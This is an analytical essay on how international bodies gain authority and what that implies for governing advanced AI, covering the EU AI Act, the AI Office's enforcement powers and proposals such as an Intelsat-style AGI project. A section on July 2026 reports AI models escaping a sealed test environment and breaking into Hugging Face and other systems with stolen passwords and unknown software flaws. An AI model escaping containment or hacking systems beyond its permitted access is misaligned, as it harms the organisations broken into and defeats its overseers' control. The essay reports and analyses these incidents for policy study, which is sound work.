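The table shows whether six conditions held in these attempts and in the European, UN and nuclear cases. "Leader pays" means that a strong state bore a large share of the cost. "Enforcement" means that someone other than the member governments could make a state comply. "Bearable stakes" means that a government could lose a decision without losing control of something vital, such as its army. A condition is "disputed" if it held for only some members or if the evidence is mixed. For the two plans that never took effect, the marks refer to the proposed terms.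 All the marks are judgements, and another reader might change several.

| Case | Joint gain | Costly to stay out | Leader pays | Enforcement | Similar members | Bearable stakes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal and steel, 1951 | Present | Present | Disputed | Disputed | Present | Present | Founded, often ignored |
| European army, 1954 | Present | Absent | Disputed | Present | Present | Absent | Refused |
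| Single European Act, 1986 | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Vetoes given up |
| EU enlargement, 2004 | Present | Present | Present | Disputed | Disputed | Present | Ten new members |
| Bank supervision, 2014 | Present | Present | Disputed | Present | Disputed | Disputed | New powers for the ECB |
| UN Security Council, 1945 | Present | Disputed | Present | Disputed | Absent | Disputed | Wide powers, five vetoes |
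| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Present | Absent | Disputed | Present | Absent | Absent | Refused |
| IAEA inspections | Present | Disputed | Present | Disputed | Absent | Present | Nearly worldwide |
| East African Community, 1967 | Disputed | Absent | Absent | Absent | Disputed | Present | Collapsed in 1977 |
| Mercosur, 1991 | Present | Disputed | Disputed | Absent | Present | Present | Stagnated |
| Andean court, 1984 | Disputed | Absent | Absent | Disputed | Present | Present | Effective in one field |

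A joint gain explains little, because both of the plans that governments refused also offered one. Having similar members was not enough for the European army plan to succeed, and the IAEA did not need them. How much governments stood to lose by staying out best separates the cases where authority grew from the rest. Authority grew in all four cases where that loss was clearly high, and where it was low the plan failed, collapsed or stayed narrow. But the loss is much easier to judge once one knows who joined, and eleven well-known cases are too few to rank six conditions.

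## The EU as a regulator of AI models

The EU has already taken on some authority over companies that develop advanced AI. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, allows the European Commission to demand information from these companies, order them to make a model safer and fine them. The High Authority could similarly fine steel firms in the 1950s, but those firms were in the member states, whereas most leading AI developers are in the United States.

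### A law about the market

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 under the treaty article that lets a majority of governments pass single-market laws. It argued that if every country wrote its own AI rules, a company might have to comply with 27 sets of them. The EU has no general power to regulate dangerous technologies, so the law needed a justification based on trade. The Court of Justice checks such justifications, and in 2000 it annulled an EU ban on tobacco advertising because much of the ban did nothing to help trade.

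Because of this legal basis, most of the Act's duties begin when a company puts a product on the EU market, and research and testing before that point are largely exempt.

The 2021 draft sorted AI by use, with strict rules for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants. It barely covered general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their own products. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the European Parliament pressed for rules on the models themselves. France, Germany and Italy objected in November 2023 and proposed codes of conduct instead. France had a promising young developer, Mistral, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. A compromise in December put the heavier duties only on the most powerful models. The ambassadors of all 27 governments backed the text the following February, although a qualified majority would have been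 enough.

### Why Brussels supervises the models

National authorities enforce most of the Act, but the AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. One reason is that 27 national authorities would otherwise have had to examine the same model separately, and there were too few experts for that. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also notes that only a handful of companies develop the most powerful models. National inspectors, by contrast, already knew the toys, machines and medical devices into which firms were putting AI.

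Experience with data protection law probably mattered too. Under that law, a company is supervised mainly by the regulator in the country where it has its European headquarters. For many American technology firms that country is Ireland, and other countries complained for years that the Irish regulator was slow.

The arrangement resembles the way the ECB and national authorities divide bank supervision. Governments asked for much less in return this time, probably because few of them had an AI developer to protect or a national AI supervisor to give up.

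### The computing threshold

The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model falls into this group by default if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A common estimate of the number of operations is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations and stay below the threshold. One with 300 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need 2.7 × 10²⁵ and exceed it. In 2024 the Commission thought that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros.

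The threshold creates only a presumption, which a company can contest by showing that its model lacks dangerous capabilities, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as the model's size and the quality of its training data.

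The Commission can change the computing-power threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council objects within three months, so no single government can block it. Recital 111 of the Act provides for adjustments as algorithms and hardware improve, but it is not obvious which way the threshold should move. It should rise as developers use more computing power if the aim is to single out the most advanced models, but fall as algorithms improve if the aim is to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability. Tests of what a model can do would avoid part of this problem, and the Act lets the Commission add them.

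### Duties and the code of practice

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. A developer of a model with systemic risk must also test it, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The risks to consider include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

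The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough. Independent experts therefore drafted a code of practice, published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, a developer sets out in advance which risks it will accept and sends the AI Office a report on each new model. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show another way that it meets them.

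Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code that summer. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The first list of signatories included no Chinese developers.

Campaigners thought the companies had too much influence over the drafting. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* summarises an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that American companies made up nearly half of the organisations invited to special workshops for model developers. It is harder to show that this unequal access affected the text, and the drafters needed to know how the companies tested their models. The AI Office's heavy dependence on what developers report about themselves is a more lasting weakness. An open letter to EU leaders in November 2026 asked for the means to check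 those reports, including claims about computing power.

### The powers that began in August 2026

The duties on developers of new models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, the AI Office has been able to take increasingly serious steps to enforce them.

1. It talks to the developer about compliance. The European Commission calls these technical dialogues its "first tool of choice".
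2. It formally requests information. Refusing a request can bring a fine by itself, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* points out.
3. It demands access to the model and evaluates it.
4. It requires the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it from the EU market.
5. It fines the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

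A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million and could challenge the fine before the Court of Justice.

The AI Office has a small staff for such large powers. Earlier in 2026, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Next Web counted 36 in the unit that would use the new powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the Office, but advisers cannot replace full-time staff who can spend weeks testing a model.

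### What governments kept for themselves

The Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A developer that sells a model to both banks and armies still has duties under the Act. The Commission's 2021 draft exempted only military uses, and governments widened the exemption. They could cite the EU treaties, which leave national security solely to each state.

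With AI, governments gave the Commission power over private companies, most of them foreign, but none over their own armed forces or intelligence agencies. Member states had kept military matters under national control before. The French parliament rejected a common European army in 1954, and Euratom's inspectors have never had access to France's military material. Excluding military and intelligence use of AI leaves a large gap in oversight, because the ability to find flaws in software that makes a model worrying to regulators also makes it useful to intelligence agencies.

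### Postponements and American pressure

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the AI omnibus, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. Parliament adopted it in June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It also banned, from 2 December 2026, systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

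The United States had been pressing the EU to regulate less. In February 2025 Vice-President J. D. Vance attacked "excessive regulation" of AI at a summit in Paris. In August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. In December the Commission fined Musk's social network X €120 million under a different law, the Digital Services Act. The American government then barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed that law, from entering the country.

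Many European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a delay, so the postponement was probably not just a concession to Washington. The omnibus also kept the start date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, the rules that most affect American developers. American pressure may have made the Commission more careful, but it still opened another investigation into X in January 2026, weeks after the travel ban on Breton, this time over sexual images made with X's AI tool, Grok.

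### The break-ins of July 2026

The AI Office had to consider a serious case before it could use its powers. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models used stolen passwords and previously unknown software flaws (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Nine days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during security tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

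The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies around the world and mostly concerned safety and copyright. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the break-ins, but the Office found the documents insufficient. It asked developers of the most advanced models about outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

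In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing their replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By then it had not found that either company broke the law.

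It may struggle to do so because the models escaped during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not cover development and testing, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting a model into service. A Commission official answered that the Act applies once an escaped model affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both arguments and the Commission's comparison to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

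Scannell's reading of the exemption for work done before a model goes on sale is the more natural one. But Faegre Drinker describes only one of the two OpenAI models as unreleased, and if the other was already on the market, the exemption is harder to invoke for that model. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, think the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but may not cover future incidents. A company could keep its strongest model for its own use and never sell it, and a law based on the single market has the least power over such a model.

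### Whether a large market is enough

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread abroad without a treaty. Companies want to sell to Europe's roughly 450 million people, so they follow its rules, and they follow them everywhere if making separate versions is expensive. Bradford argues that the effect also requires a capable regulator, strict rules, and customers who cannot easily move elsewhere.

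AI models fit this argument in part. Training one is expensive and a developer usually does it once, so safety tests carried out for Europe also benefit users in Brazil or Japan. Most leading Western developers signed the code, which supports Bradford's view, although several already published their own safety policies. A 2025 California law also requires safety plans and incident reports, but it is hard to tell how much Europe influenced it. In September 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluation of AI models. Constantin (2026) observes in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that much of what Amodei wanted was already European law, though Amodei did not mention it.

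Developers can also keep a product out of Europe. In 2024 Meta chose not to release models that handle both images and text in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, and Apple delayed its AI features there until 2025. Both decisions were mainly about data protection and competition law, and many products withheld this way were released there later. But blocking a region costs far less than training a second model, so developers may meet European safety rules everywhere and still release their products in Europe last.

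Europe has few frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. That made the Act easier to pass, since few governments had one to defend, but it also makes the Act harder to enforce. The ECB can close a bank in Frankfurt by withdrawing its licence, but the AI Office cannot stop a training run in Texas. The most it can do is remove a model from the EU market, which would also take it away from the European businesses and hospitals that use it. This threat is believable while a rival offers something nearly as good, but would be much less so against a developer well ahead of the rest, whose model might also be the most dangerous.

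## Could a global body for advanced AI grow in the same way?

The EU can fine an AI developer that sells to Europeans. No body has a similar power worldwide, and the United Nations, which has the widest membership, has so far kept to advice and discussion. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, warned in June 2026 that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. The Dialogue first met in Geneva that July and will meet again in New York in 2027. GDN Online reported that the organisers did not intend it to produce a treaty.

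At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop, within a year, a worldwide framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). But Guterres leaves office at the end of December (The Munich Eye's *Antonio Guterres urges AI risk framework within a year at Barbados summit*). His successor will inherit the deadline and can only try to persuade governments to meet it.

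### Declarations and talks

Some governments have started to discuss a stronger body. On 21 September leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses a capability threshold. Neither the United States nor China signed. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes how the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, recruited Canada's Mark Carney by text message. Carney has since proposed a global "technology stability" body.

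Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call, which President Macron hosted on 9 November. By the next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, among them Britain and Japan, and nine companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The developers promised to support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promised to build ways to shut their models down, even during training. On paper, that goes further than the EU's AI Act, which largely exempts work done before a model reaches the market, but the promise is voluntary.

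The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion in Paris, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration (Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it lacks enforcement power.

Washington and Beijing are holding their own talks. In September they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the American statement calls this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because President Trump dislikes the term "AI". The name therefore does not mean that the talks are about machines cleverer than people. In Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed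 to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this would work.

At home, Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity. In September he brought together AI executives who signed an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026)). Xi has been more measured and says the technology must develop under human control, but China has not offered to let outsiders verify that its AI does.

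None of these bodies or declarations can bind a state, so a government can ignore them without penalty. The UN Security Council could in principle order every country to restrict AI development, but the United States and China can each veto such an order.

### Bess's case for small steps

Michael Bess would not find this weakness surprising or fatal. In *Planet in Peril* he compares modest reforms to compound interest, because they add up to large changes if people keep making them. Western European countries that had been at war until 1945 signed the Maastricht Treaty in 1992, after what Bess calls "ten thousand small, incremental steps". He also cites the environmental movement, which changed most industries without winning everyone over. Even countries that distrust one another can take such steps, as he shows with the United States and the Soviet Union, which had accepted limited inspections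 of each other's military sites by the 1980s, during the Cold War.

Bess hopes that similar steps will eventually give the UN weighted voting, a larger Security Council and no vetoes. It would coordinate only matters that are truly global, such as military security and dangerous technologies. But in Bess (2022), *How to Escape the Sovereignty Trap*, a chapter of the same book, he gives five reasons why the world cannot simply copy Europe:

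1. Cultural and political differences are much greater among the world's countries than within Europe.
2. The gap between rich and poor is also much wider and harder to close.
3. Globalisation has caused a backlash that has brought nationalist leaders to power.
4. Global institutions that promote cultural integration, such as UNESCO, are weak.
5. Racism and hostility to foreigners are growing in many countries.

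These reasons count heavily against a world version of the EU, which would take on one subject after another, but less against a body with a single job. The IAEA and many other task-specific organisations have grown large without much shared culture among their members. A world AI agency would not have to move workers across borders or pay for poor regions, so xenophobia and inequality would obstruct it less than they would a world union.

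The third reason applies to any design, because a leader who won office by attacking international institutions will be reluctant to create another. The five reasons leave out what may be the hardest problems for AI, such as its military value and the rivalry between the two countries that lead in it.

### How Intelsat gained its members

In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the research group Forethought argues that the best model for governing advanced AI is Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites. According to the paper, the United States was far enough ahead in the technology to build the system alone. It chose a joint project because it wanted to impress poorer countries during the Cold War, and because the telephone company AT&T was otherwise likely to build a private network serving mainly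 rich ones.

American negotiators began with a small group: European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. They kept the UN out because they thought the Soviet Union might delay the talks and poorer countries would demand one vote each. The Europeans considered a rival system but lacked the technology, so they negotiated together for the best terms they could get. Members put in capital and paid to use the satellites. In return they got the service, a share of the profits, free access to the technical knowledge and the right to own their ground stations.

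Votes depended on how much international telephone traffic a country had, which gave the United States 60.1% at first and never less than 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% of the vote from other members. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5% if there was no agreement after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia held exactly 8.5% between them, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

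The Europeans accepted American control partly because it was temporary. The first agreements required a new negotiation, and the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%. By then many developing countries had joined. The Soviet Union set up a competitor in 1971, but it stayed small.

### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies this model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The proposed founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that matter to the supply of advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI and would ban the most advanced AI training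 elsewhere on their territory.

The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries could vote. The United States could therefore decide most questions alone. Major ones, such as what goals to give the AI or whether to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. The United States alone, or any four of the nine founders, could block such a decision.

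A country that stayed out but stopped training frontier models would get cheap access to the project's AI, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Non-members that kept training frontier models would lose all trade in AI products. Forethought wants China to join as an ordinary member, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make this easier.

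Forethought calls the plan tentative and "almost certainly off-base in the specifics", but the plan is unusually clear about why each side might agree. Its main drawback is that it would put the world's most powerful technology under a project that one government mostly controls. The two-thirds rule limits that control only if the American government keeps obeying it after AGI exists.

### Three other designs

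*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a plan that researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative helped to write, would leave the United States out. It addresses "bridge powers", middle-sized powers with some AI talent and computing capacity. It argues that if such a country relies on American or Chinese models, the supplier can copy its data, raise prices or cut it off, but if it uses fewer of them, its economy and army fall behind.

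The blueprint proposes that countries build frontier models together. It estimates that a leading training run could cost $6.6 billion by 2028 and the computers for it more than $20 billion, which is too much for most countries to pay alone. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in a country other than the United States and China, so a well-funded project might attract many of them.

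This resembles the founding of the European Coal and Steel Community more than the other designs do, because the members would be similarly powerful and none could easily dominate. But they would start far behind the United States, which had almost fourteen times as much AI computing capacity as the rest of the G7 combined in October 2025, according to the blueprint's figures. The members would also depend on American chip designs, and Euratom's history suggests that some would keep favouring their own national firms. Even if the project succeeded, it would add another competitor at the frontier. Members might use their model to bargain for global rules, or they might join the race.

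*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether each country's regulator enforces agreed minimum standards. Members would refuse imports that involve AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries AI chips. Aviation already works somewhat like this. A UN agency audits how well countries oversee airline safety, and the United States restricts airlines from countries that fail its own checks.

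Countries would join to keep their export markets, much as candidates adopt EU law to enter the single market. National regulators would do the daily enforcement, so the organisation could be small. But the threat of closing markets works only if the group includes large ones. A group without the United States would hurt its own businesses by shutting out American AI. The EU's AI Office already has this difficulty. The plan also covers only civilian uses.

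The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group, wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which it believes would kill everyone. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies a 2025 book by two of its leaders, would ban any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations. That is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Developers would have to report runs above 10²² in advance, and a new agency could stop those runs.

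The agency's council would have fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. But it would decide by majority, with no veto, even on sending inspectors to a suspected secret site. Countries outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips, and members would help prevent them from developing superintelligence. Fear would be the main reason to join. The five powers insisted on a veto in 1945, and only governments convinced by MIRI's prediction would probably give it up here.

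| Design | Main reason to join | What a member gives up | Who has most influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | A share of the profits and some control | Frontier training outside the project | The United States |
| Middle-power blueprint | Less dependence on the United States and China | Money, chips and separate national projects | The members jointly |
| Certification | Access to members' markets | Weaker rules for civilian AI | Members with large markets |
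| MIRI treaty | Fear of extinction, and access to chips | All frontier training | A council without vetoes |

### Would a leader and a follower join?

The inequality that described candidates for EU membership can help to compare their positions:

(*p* − *q*) × *d*ᵗ × *R* > *C*

As before, *p* and *q* are the chances of getting the reward *R* with and without complying, *C* is the cost, and *d*ᵗ is the discount for the wait.

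In the Intelsat design, the leader is the United States and the followers are allies with no leading developer of their own. A follower's reward is access to AGI and a say in how people use it, and it gives up little by promising not to train models it could hardly afford. The leader's reward is money and talent from other countries, a secure supply of chips and fewer rivals, and it gives up sole control. The numbers below are invented, based on a reward of 100 for each side, a wait of three years and a loss of 5% a year.

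| Invented case | *p* | *q* | Left side | Cost | Joins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower that trusts the leader | 0.6 | 0.2 | 34.3 | 20 | Yes |
| Follower that doubts the leader | 0.4 | 0.2 | 17.1 | 20 | No |
| Leader sure of its allies' supplies | 0.9 | 0.7 | 17.1 | 40 | No |
| Leader that could lose those supplies | 0.9 | 0.3 | 51.4 | 40 | Yes |

The follower's decision depends on whether it expects the leader to keep its word once AGI exists. To make the leader's promise more believable, Forethought proposes putting half of the project's data centres outside the United States and giving every founder a switch that could turn the computers off. The founders would also split the finished model into encrypted parts, and nobody could use it unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

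Whether the United States, the current leader in AI, would join depends on what it can get without joining. It already gets a lot, since allies sell it chips and chip-making equipment, and their researchers move to California by choice. Forethought suggests that allies could threaten to withhold these things. For example, the Dutch company ASML makes machines that every advanced chip factory needs. But such a threat would be a serious risk for many of these allies, because the United States protects them militarily and could retaliate.

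When the EU enlarged, its members had a market and money that the applicants wanted. By contrast, the United States, whose membership would matter most to a global AI body, already has most of what that body could offer. It would have more reason to join if it came to fear the AI that it or China was building, but a better treaty would not create that fear.

### Objections to the comparison with Europe

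France, West Germany and Italy were similar in size, and all three relied on American protection. The United States and China are dominant rivals with no outside protector. An agreement between them would still need only two signatures, and the Soviet Union and the United States, arguably worse enemies, managed to sign the START treaty in 1991 after nine years of intermittent talks. It limited each to 6,000 nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, and gave no one the power to outvote them. This precedent suggests that Washington and Beijing could agree on limits, but it gives little reason to expect that either would obey a majority of other countries.

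**Military value.** European governments have kept military matters out of common control. Intelsat avoided the problem because armed forces could launch their own satellites. That would not work with AGI, because a separate military project could be as dangerous as the one under common control. Forethought concedes that military uses will make sharing harder, and proposes starting with allies that already share intelligence.

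A weapon that its owner cannot control may have less military value than it seems to. Governments that worry about losing control of AI share some interest in preventing that, as Trump and Xi implicitly accepted in Shenzhen. How much they will give up to prevent it depends on how likely they think it is, and they disagree about that.

**Verification.** MIRI's draft shows what checking would involve. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored building. Sixteen of these chips can perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ they would need

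10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds

or about two years of running at full speed. The rule would therefore make secret training slow for anyone who stayed below the chip limit. But a data centre with 100,000 of the same chips could reach the banned level in about three hours. Nuclear inspectors used to visit Iraq's main site twice a year, and inspectors of AI would have to watch the large sites all the time.

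Continuous monitoring of the data centres used for advanced AI seems possible, since they are few, huge and easy to recognise by their electricity use. It would also be intrusive, because the same building might be running a bank's software or a military model. The monitors would have to show what kind of work the chips were doing without revealing its contents, and rival governments have never relied on such a method to monitor each other.

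**Private developers.** States could pool coal and steel because they could regulate the mines and mills. Some people doubt that states can still regulate AI companies, which employ most of the experts. But the companies are subject to national law, and several have asked for more of it. On 23 September the heads of major AI firms urged the UN to regulate their technology, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Others, including the heads of Nvidia and Meta, want to develop it at full speed.

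Intelsat is a partly encouraging precedent. The American government set up a new private company, COMSAT, to manage the system, which pre-empted AT&T's own plans. But AT&T had not yet built its network, while today's AI companies have finished products and very large investments to protect. Their governments could still overrule them, though doing so would probably be very difficult politically.

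If a member of the single market breaks the rules, its partners lose some trade and can sue. European governments could also learn from broken promises, because a cheated steel producer was still in business the next year. If one state secretly built a much more powerful AI, the others might have no later chance to respond. Forethought's switches and divided models are meant to deal with defection, as was the 1946 plan to spread nuclear plants among countries. They might stop a government from seizing the common project, but not a secret project elsewhere. MIRI would add the threat of action against violators, which is hard to believe when the violator has nuclear weapons.

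### How long these bodies took to create

Even a workable design is of little use if it arrives too late. The table shows how many months passed between the first public proposal or commitment and each arrangement taking effect.

| Arrangement | Proposed | Agreed | In effect | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | October 1943 | June 1945 | October 1945 | 24 |
| Coal and Steel Community | May 1950 | April 1951 | July 1952 | 26 |
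| ECB bank supervision | June 2012 | October 2013 | November 2014 | 28 |
| Intelsat, first agreements | May 1961 | August 1964 | August 1964 | 39 |
| IAEA | December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | 44 |
| AI Act, until enforcement on AI models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2026 | 63 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | December 1961 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 99 |

The median time from proposal to starting work was 39 months. If governments proposed a body in December 2026, it would start work in March 2030 at that pace, or in December 2028 if they moved as fast as they did for the UN. These figures cover only the plans that succeeded; the plan for a European army lasted 46 months and produced nothing.

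Forecasts for AI differ so much that they lead to opposite conclusions about whether there is time to build a global body. The "Q3.5 Timelines Update", published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports that its forecasters all think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. If they are right, none of the seven arrangements would have been ready in time. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel hosted the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, which would leave time even for something as slow as the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

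In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but people and organisations to adapt more slowly, which will delay the effects. The delay would give regulators more time to deal with changes in work or medicine, but it is less reassuring for an AI that can break into computers, since that harm doesn't depend on businesses reorganising first.

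International bodies can also take years after they start work to gain important powers. The Court of Justice established direct effect eleven years after the coal and steel treaty took effect, and the IAEA approved its stronger inspections forty years after it opened. Bess sets his reformed UN in 2100 and a global government around 2150. He may well be right that small steps add up for institutions in general, but on most current forecasts that process would be far too slow for AI. A global AI body would probably need its main powers from the start, when they are hardest to get.

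### Whether a crisis or AI could speed things up

Governments have sometimes moved much faster after a fright. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by the end of October a treaty was in force that required countries to notify others of nuclear accidents. The duty was narrow, and an existing agency, the IAEA, had already published guidelines on the subject. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American, Soviet and British governments took less than a year to ban nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They had been discussing a ban since 1958, and they left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections.

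Both cases suggest that a crisis helps governments finish what they have already prepared, but that they will still avoid the part they find most intrusive. The AI break-ins of July 2026 fit this so far. Within four months they had helped produce the September appeal and the Paris Call, which includes a promise to share information about serious incidents. A binding duty to report such incidents could plausibly follow within a year. Inspections of data centres would take longer. A crisis might also make each government more determined to get ahead of the others. Hiroshima led to both the Baruch Plan and a Soviet crash programme to build a bomb.

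AI itself might shorten the talks. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, had a language model write statements for British discussion groups that disagreed about politics. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. A similar tool could help diplomats compare drafts and find trades that each side would accept. But rival governments keep secrets from each other, unlike members of the public discussing a policy, and China would hardly trust a mediator that an American company had trained.

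Bringing a treaty into force can take longer than drafting it. The six founders of the Coal and Steel Community negotiated their treaty in ten months, then waited another fifteen for it to take effect. Even if AI helps draft a treaty, parliaments still have to vote on it. Governments can ratify quickly if they want to, as they did with the UN Charter in four months, but that depends on domestic politics.

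Intelsat's founders saved time by signing a temporary agreement and leaving the hardest questions for later. Forethought proposes doing the same, with a permanent settlement due five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. The Europeans could accept the delay in 1964 because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, which would improve Europe's position in the next round. If the leader in AI expected its advantage to grow, it would have less reason to promise a second negotiation, and its partners would have less reason to believe the promise.
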